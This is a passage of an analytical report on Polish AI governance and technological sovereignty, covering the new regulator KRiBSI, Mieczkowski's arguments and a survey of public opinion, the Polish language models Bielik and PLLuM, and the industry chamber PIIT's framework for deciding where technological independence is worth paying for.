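KRiBSI can inspect companies and public bodies, demand documents and access to their systems, and impose the fines set out in the AI Act. Anyone can complain to it. If a system directly threatens life, health, safety or fundamental rights, KRiBSI can order its operator to stop using it or take it off the market, with immediate effect. Companies can appeal to a court in Warsaw, and an appeal suspends any fine. The law does not cover national defence, the secret services or most research.

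Two parts of the law address what the seven associations wanted in 2021. A company can pay 150 zloty to ask KRiBSI how the rules apply to its case and get an answer that binds the regulator. KRiBSI has 30 days to reply, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the company's own interpretation counts as the official opinion. This gives small firms the certainty the associations asked for, but an overloaded office could approve weak arguments by default. KRiBSI can correct a wrong opinion later, but a company that relied on it in the meantime must not suffer for doing so.

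The law also provides for sandboxes, which are free for small and medium-sized firms and last six to 12 months. Participants can get exemptions from certain duties, such as technical documentation. KRiBSI runs the sandboxes and chooses participants through a competition, so start-ups still can't set up their own.

A single new regulator is unusual in the EU. Of the 19 countries that had chosen or proposed their authorities by early 2026, 17 divided the work among several existing bodies, interface found. France planned to use 14, and Ireland and Latvia 13 each. Only Lithuania and Poland picked a single authority, and Lithuania gave the job to its existing telecoms regulator. Spain created a new AI agency in 2023 but shares the work among seven bodies.

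Poland's digital ministry argued that the country has too few AI specialists for every regulator to hire its own, and that public offices would compete for the same people. Mieczkowski makes a similar case against separate IT teams in every ministry. The drawback of a single office is that it has to understand hospitals, banks, schools and the police. When Norway had the same examiners supervise both banks and insurers, it lost more in specialist knowledge than it gained in consistency. The four members from other regulators should help, although none comes from health or education.

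KRiBSI is also smaller and less independent than the digital ministry first intended. In September 2025 the ministry proposed a separate bureau with 100 staff by 2027 and 448 million zloty over ten years. The finance ministry objected to the cost and to creating a new agency. By February 2026 the plan was down to 70 staff inside the digital ministry and about 278 million zloty. The yearly spending limits in Dziennik Ustaw add up to 248 million for 2026–2035, about 45 per cent less than the first proposal if the figures cover the same costs. The finance ministry would probably also object to the much larger authority that Mieczkowski wants.

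Under the final law, inspectors are employees of the digital ministry, and its director general manages them in cooperation with KRiBSI's chair. They are formally independent when they act for the regulator. The first chair, Pamela Krzypkowska, used to head the ministry's research and innovation department. The Sejm appointed her on 18 September 2026, and her first priority is labelling deepfakes, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). KRiBSI may have to judge AI systems that the ministry promotes, such as PLLuM, though none of this proves that the ministry will interfere.

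Mieczkowski's organisations could get a formal advisory role in this work. A Social Council for AI, with nine to 15 unpaid members, will advise the Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji (KRiBSI). The council can ask KRiBSI to open cases, but its opinions are not binding. Technology chambers of commerce can nominate candidates, as can foundations whose statutory aims include AI, new technologies or digital education. KIGEiT and the Digital Poland Foundation appear to qualify. Recruitment for the council has begun, according to KRiBSI's website.

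## What does he mean by technological sovereignty, and where do Polish language models fit?

Mieczkowski considers a country technologically sovereign when it controls its key digital resources, even if it doesn't make all of them. In his 2026 essay on France, Germany and Denmark, he explicitly rules out autarky and isolation from the world market. He wants state systems that can exchange data, no dependence on a single supplier, and protection for citizens' data under European standards. He also wants Poland to create more intellectual property, and he wants technology companies to pay their taxes locally.

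These aims don't always go together. A ministry that runs American open-source software on its own servers has a good deal of control but creates little Polish intellectual property. A Polish supplier may pay all its taxes in Poland and still lock its customers in. *Cyfrowy bilans Polski* (Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski, 2025), a study for the state research network Łukasiewicz, names the school software company Librus as a domestic monopolist.

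### The risks he names

In *Cyberbezpieczeństwo fundamentem nowoczesnej suwerenności państwa*, Mieczkowski (2025) describes most of the dangers he has in mind. About a quarter of military equipment now consists of digital components, and he says the war in Ukraine has shown that intruders can switch weapons off remotely or change how they work. American laws such as the Cloud Act give US agencies access to data held in the cloud, wherever the servers are. Foreign services that read Polish officials' messages could blackmail them or influence policy. Disinformation can sway elections. His example is the Brexit referendum, although how much false content affected that vote is disputed.

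The foundation's later report on sovereignty adds that Poland could lose access to semiconductors, graphics processors or rare earth metals in a war or trade dispute.

His best example of a country controlling technology it didn't build is Israel, which negotiated the right to modify the software of the F-35 fighters it bought and full control over their onboard computer systems. He wants Poland to be able to inspect source code and certify military hardware in the same way. For civilian use, he recommends a secure government cloud, independent checks on technology purchases and a gradual move to open-source software.

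Some of his other examples support remedies other than local technology. He says the greatest cyber threats come from human error, and cites a foundation survey in which 45 per cent of Poles fell for personalised phishing. A Polish email system would not stop an official from giving away a password. He also mentions the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update disabled millions of computers. A European supplier could make the same mistake, so the outage is a better argument for using several suppliers than for local ones.

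His main writings on sovereignty do not appear to discuss the risk of people losing control over AI systems themselves.

### Demand first, research last

Fundacja Digital Poland's *Suwerenność technologiczna Polski i Europy* (March 2026) presents his case at greater length. Michał Boni, the foundation's president, signed the foreword. The introduction, which contains the main argument, is unsigned. Mieczkowski probably wrote it, since the credits list him as main author and editor, but it also represents the foundation's position.

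Mieczkowski starts from the claim that Europe gave up its position in technology through its own choices. The EU opened its markets while Asian countries protected theirs with local certificates and closed public procurement. European companies moved production to Asia and lost know-how. Consumers and businesses handed their data to "free" platforms, which later used it to build AI. Fines for monopolies were too low to change their behaviour, and without a single capital market, European savings went into American technology companies.

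Much of this is plausible, but it's an unranked list of causes. Some of them, such as the lack of "fair share" payments from large platforms to telecoms operators, also match the interests of particular industries.

Another part of the argument is that dependence makes European companies poorer. According to the introduction, technology companies earn margins of 25–35 per cent in sovereign countries but only 5–10 per cent in the EU, where they mostly use other people's products. It gives no visible source for these figures. Even if they are right, the comparison may be between dominant platforms and ordinary IT firms, whose margins would differ even within one country.

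The other figure, a Polish deficit of about 45 billion zloty in "digital services", does have a source. Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski estimates that in 2024 Poland imported digital products worth 47.9 billion zloty and exported 2.8 billion. But "services" is the wrong word, because the estimate covers products that companies sell under their own brand, such as cloud computing, games, advertising and online marketplaces. It leaves out the work Polish programmers do for foreign clients, which is a large export.

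The 45 billion figure is also a rough estimate, although Poland very likely has a large deficit in digital products. The estimate comes from a model that combines the revenues of 187 large corporations with app downloads from 2016 to 2021, and assigns sales to the country where a company has its headquarters. The model may undercount exports of business software that has no app in the Apple or Google stores.

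Advertising, cloud computing and e-commerce make up 84 per cent of the estimated import total. The state can buy its cloud services from a Polish company, but procurement rules have little effect on where a furniture shop advertises or where people shop online. Generative AI isn't a separate item in the estimate.

The introduction argues that innovation follows production because engineers learn by solving real problems of cost and yield. It points to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where breakthroughs in chipmaking grew out of work on the production line. Without production at home, publicly funded start-ups fail or foreign companies buy them, along with their intellectual property. A foreign-owned factory isn't enough, because the important decisions are made abroad. The report's example is Intel's suspended investment near Wrocław.

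From this follows an order of action:

1. Public bodies and large companies direct their purchases to local suppliers, which gives those suppliers steady demand.
2. Suppliers build scale in mass markets such as IT, networks, AI and cybersecurity.
3. Research departments then grow out of that business, and the know-how stays in Poland.

This is a good account of chipmaking, but software has no production line in the same sense. The nearest equivalent is probably a large number of users whose problems a company has to solve, and public orders could provide some of those users. Bielik is at least a partial counterexample, since a community of developers built it without waiting for the state to create a market.

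The security argument also fits this plan less well than the economic one, because someone worried mainly about a remote shutdown would start with narrow "critical applications". The introduction calls it a mistake to concentrate on these, and puts them at 5 per cent of the market.

### Could it protect weak suppliers?

If public bodies have to prefer local products, a company can win orders even if its products aren't good, and taxpayers pay for them. Fundacja Digital Poland responds to this concern by saying that support should be precise and have sunset clauses, which end the support after a set time so that companies don't become dependent on it.

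That is the right kind of answer, but the introduction doesn't say how long support should last or what a company would have to achieve. It also ties the clauses to research and export support, so it's unclear whether a preference in public tenders would expire too. Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski describes a more developed programme in South Korea, in which five companies develop AI models and the state assesses them every six months. Only the leaders keep their funding, and the best two get full support at the end.

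The introduction also criticises buyers for writing tenders for global brands, and calls Poland the EU's leader in rigged tenders because 53.6 per cent of Polish tenders had only one bidder in 2025. A single bid is a sign of weak competition, but it doesn't prove rigging. A strict local preference could make the problem worse by excluding more bidders. Bartosz Łopiński, who runs the IT company Billennium, takes a milder position in a signed comment. He wants neutral tenders based on what a product does, without privileges for particular firms.

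### What Poles say they would accept

For the report, the research company GfK surveyed 1,000 people aged 16 to 75 online in December 2025. Of these, 56 per cent said Poland's technological sovereignty was important to them, 9 per cent said it was not, and 35 per cent couldn't say. Respondents had first read a definition that linked sovereignty with independence, security and competitiveness. This may have raised the 56 per cent figure, since few people oppose those things.

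The foundation emphasised that 71 per cent of respondents would pay more for Polish or European technology. But 40 per cent of respondents would pay at most 10 per cent extra, and only 31 per cent would pay more than that. People also tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, so these figures are probably too high.

Opinions on what the EU should do are harder to reconcile with the report's argument. The table shows seven of the survey's 13 measures.

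| Measure | Support | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for research on critical technologies | 55% | 34% |
| Mandatory European cybersecurity certificates, mainly in critical sectors | 53% | 35% |
| Preference for European products in public tenders | 47% | 39% |
| Sensitive data only with European suppliers | 46% | 38% |
| Open-source software in public administration | 39% | 47% |
| Tariffs and charges on products from outside the EU | 38% | 39% |
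| Minimum public budgets reserved for European suppliers | 35% | 49% |

Research funding is the most popular of the 13 measures in the survey, but the report puts it last in its order of action. The report puts creating demand first, yet reserved budgets, the surest way to do that, are the least popular measure. Only about 15 per cent of respondents oppose them, though, and half have no opinion. A softer preference, such as extra points for local suppliers, is much more popular. The survey therefore shows some support for favouring European products, but little for guaranteeing them a share of the market.

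Respondents also chose up to five risks that should motivate Poland and the EU. Remote shutdown of critical infrastructure came first (51 per cent), followed by espionage (48 per cent) and cuts in electronics supplies (45 per cent). The influence of foreign social media on democracy was near the bottom, at 30 per cent.

### "Fortress Europe" or mixed alliances?

When asked with whom Poland should develop its sovereignty, 29 per cent said alone, 28 per cent said mainly with EU countries and institutions, and 43 per cent preferred the EU together with trusted partners such as the United States or Japan. The report adds the first two groups together and concludes that 57 per cent want a "Fortress Europe" that relies only on Polish or EU resources. But the second group chose "mainly", so some of them may accept partners from elsewhere.

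Boni reads the same survey differently, writing in the foreword that Poles see a need for both national and European efforts, with room for companies from other countries if they respect European law. His reading fits the answers better, because the mixed option was the most popular and 71 per cent chose some form of cooperation over acting alone. It is also closer to Mieczkowski's definition, which rejects isolation.

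At least one Polish supplier in the report already works this way. Maciej Kuźniar, head of the cloud company Oktawave, describes a partnership with Google Cloud in which sensitive data can stay on Oktawave's systems while other parts of an application run on Google's. He counts this as sovereignty because the customer keeps control and can move elsewhere.

### Bielik and PLLuM

Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski describes Bielik as a community project and PLLuM as a public and scientific one. The SpeakLeash foundation develops Bielik, largely with volunteers, and has trained it at Cyfronet, a public supercomputing centre in Kraków. Universities and state research institutes, including NASK, built PLLuM with money from the digital ministry. Most of the 33 million zloty the government had listed for language models probably went to PLLuM. It's less clear how much Bielik has cost or who has paid for what.

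Bielik depends heavily on careful selection of Polish texts. In *Cyfrowa husaria czy podwykonawcy gigantów?*, Gwardys reports on a talk by Paweł Cyrta about how the model was built. Cyrta described a long series of versions and corrections, with no secret method. The developers adapt proven methods to local needs. Cyrta also warned that a small model isn't necessarily easier to train, because it has less room to store knowledge reliably.

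The latest version of Bielik came out in November 2026. It supports 56 languages and has a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Poland’s Bielik announces new 11B AI model* (2026). It still has 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. eGospodarka.pl's *Bielik 3.1* reports that it can also use outside tools and plan several steps of a task, and that its scores on tests of such work rose by up to 45 percentage points.

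SpeakLeash's president, Sebastian Kondracki, has announced a model about ten times the size of the current one, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polski model AI chce wejść do europejskiej czołówki. Twórcy ujawniają plany* (2026). Bielik had 2.8 million downloads by June, according to Bstok.pl's *Polski model AI Bielik wkrótce obsłuży 50 języków* (2026). The downloads show interest, but one user can download a model many times and never use it.

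PLLuM's progress is harder to measure. The draft AI Policy aims only for public bodies to test it by 2030, so the government still treats it partly as a trial.

Anyone can download both families of models for free and run them on their own hardware, Cyfronet's director, Marek Magryś, explains in the interview *Po co Polsce własny model AI?* (Rotkiewicz, 2026). This addresses two of Mieczkowski's risks, because no foreign company can switch off a model that runs on a hospital's own servers, and the patients' data need not leave the building. Supply cuts remain a risk because the processors still come from abroad.

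The Polish models also build partly on foreign ones. Earlier versions of Bielik started from an open model by the French company Mistral, and some versions of PLLuM started from Meta's Llama. This is no great problem if sovereignty is defined as control, but it matters more if the aim is to own the intellectual property.

### What he says about Polish models

Mieczkowski has said little in public about how good these models are. According to the Digital Poland Foundation, he said at AI Poland's launch that Polish language models help the country compete and build intellectual property at home. SpeakLeash co-founded AI Poland, and Mieczkowski sits on Bielik's business council, so he is connected to one of the two projects, although nothing suggests that he makes money from it.

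His criticism of state-built software could apply to PLLuM, because state institutes helped build it and a Polish alternative exists outside government. He doesn't appear to have said whether it does.

His complaint seems to apply only in part. He objects partly because such systems are closed, but companies can download PLLuM and build products on it. The report he edited also describes how Japan, France, Brazil and India fund open models in their own languages, and presents this as part of a successful strategy. Bielik isn't purely private either, since it has relied on a public computing centre.

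The conflict would be clearer if ministries had to use PLLuM, or if a state institute built every application on it. His argument would then favour open tenders in which companies could offer Bielik, PLLuM or another model. Bielik might gain from that, so he has reason to mention his seat on its council when the subject comes up.

### Own models, or better use of other people's?

Mieczkowski told the AI Made in Poland conference on 13 March 2026 that Europe had the talent and ideas but gave away much of its influence through a fragmented market, poorly organised capital and naive industrial policy. He saw signs of change in shared European computing centres, common data spaces and plans to turn innovation hubs into AI centres for smaller firms.

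A panel then asked whether AI sovereignty was a real strategy or an expensive illusion. Gwardys, who moderated it, reports that all four speakers thought sovereignty made sense, so nobody argued for the illusion. They gave different reasons:

- Mieczkowski warned that relying on other people's models and infrastructure is a risk to daily operations as well as to the economy.
- Szymon Łukasik, who heads NASK's centre for AI safety research, stressed control over versions and continuity. A company that depends on an outside model may find one day that the supplier has withdrawn it or changed the terms.
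- Andrzej Sobczak, a professor at the Warsaw School of Economics, saw Polish models as a long-term investment in skills and capacity.
- Jacek Wojcieszyński, an IT architect, thought Poland could gain more from the software around models, which connects them to other systems and checks their work.

Łukasik's point is the most practical argument for having a local model, even one weaker than the best foreign systems. An office that has tested a particular version can keep using it for years. But any downloadable model offers this, including a French or Chinese one, so the argument doesn't show that the model has to be Polish. Wojcieszyński's approach is cheaper and lets companies switch to better models as they appear, but it works only if they avoid lock-in.

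The IT chamber PIIT is closer to Wojcieszyński's position. Its January 2026 paper, *Jak zbudować strategiczną suwerenność technologiczną w obszarze AI unikając autarkii* (Krzemińska and Stokalski, 2026), rejects self-sufficiency as unrealistic for a country without the necessary industry, capital or market. It recommends using several suppliers, Polish and foreign, and keeping control of the most important parts. It argues that Poland should begin with specific uses in important sectors, because these create demand for models, data and skills. It supports local models, especially medium-sized ones, as a means to those uses.

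They also offer a way to decide where independence is worth paying for. They define exposure as the probability of a disruption multiplied by the cost of replacing the technology, and the higher the exposure, the lower the sovereignty. For example, if a hypothetical service has a 1 per cent chance of being cut off in a given year and would cost 500 million zloty to replace, the exposure is 5 million zloty a year. A local alternative that costs 10 million zloty more each year would not be worth it on this measure, but it would be if the risk were 5 per cent.

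The formula leaves out the damage done while a system is down. For a power grid or a hospital, that damage could be much greater than the cost of new software, which strengthens Mieczkowski's case in those areas. Such damage matters less for ordinary office programs, so his preference for local suppliers there depends mainly on the economic argument.

Krzemińska and Stokalski agree with him that Poland needs stronger coordination. They propose a permanent body with stable funding and protection from changes of government, and cite the central bank as a model. The body would test AI systems for critical uses, maintain shared infrastructure and monitor how dependent the country is. Mieczkowski's proposed authority would have a wider role, covering the design of all the state's IT systems.
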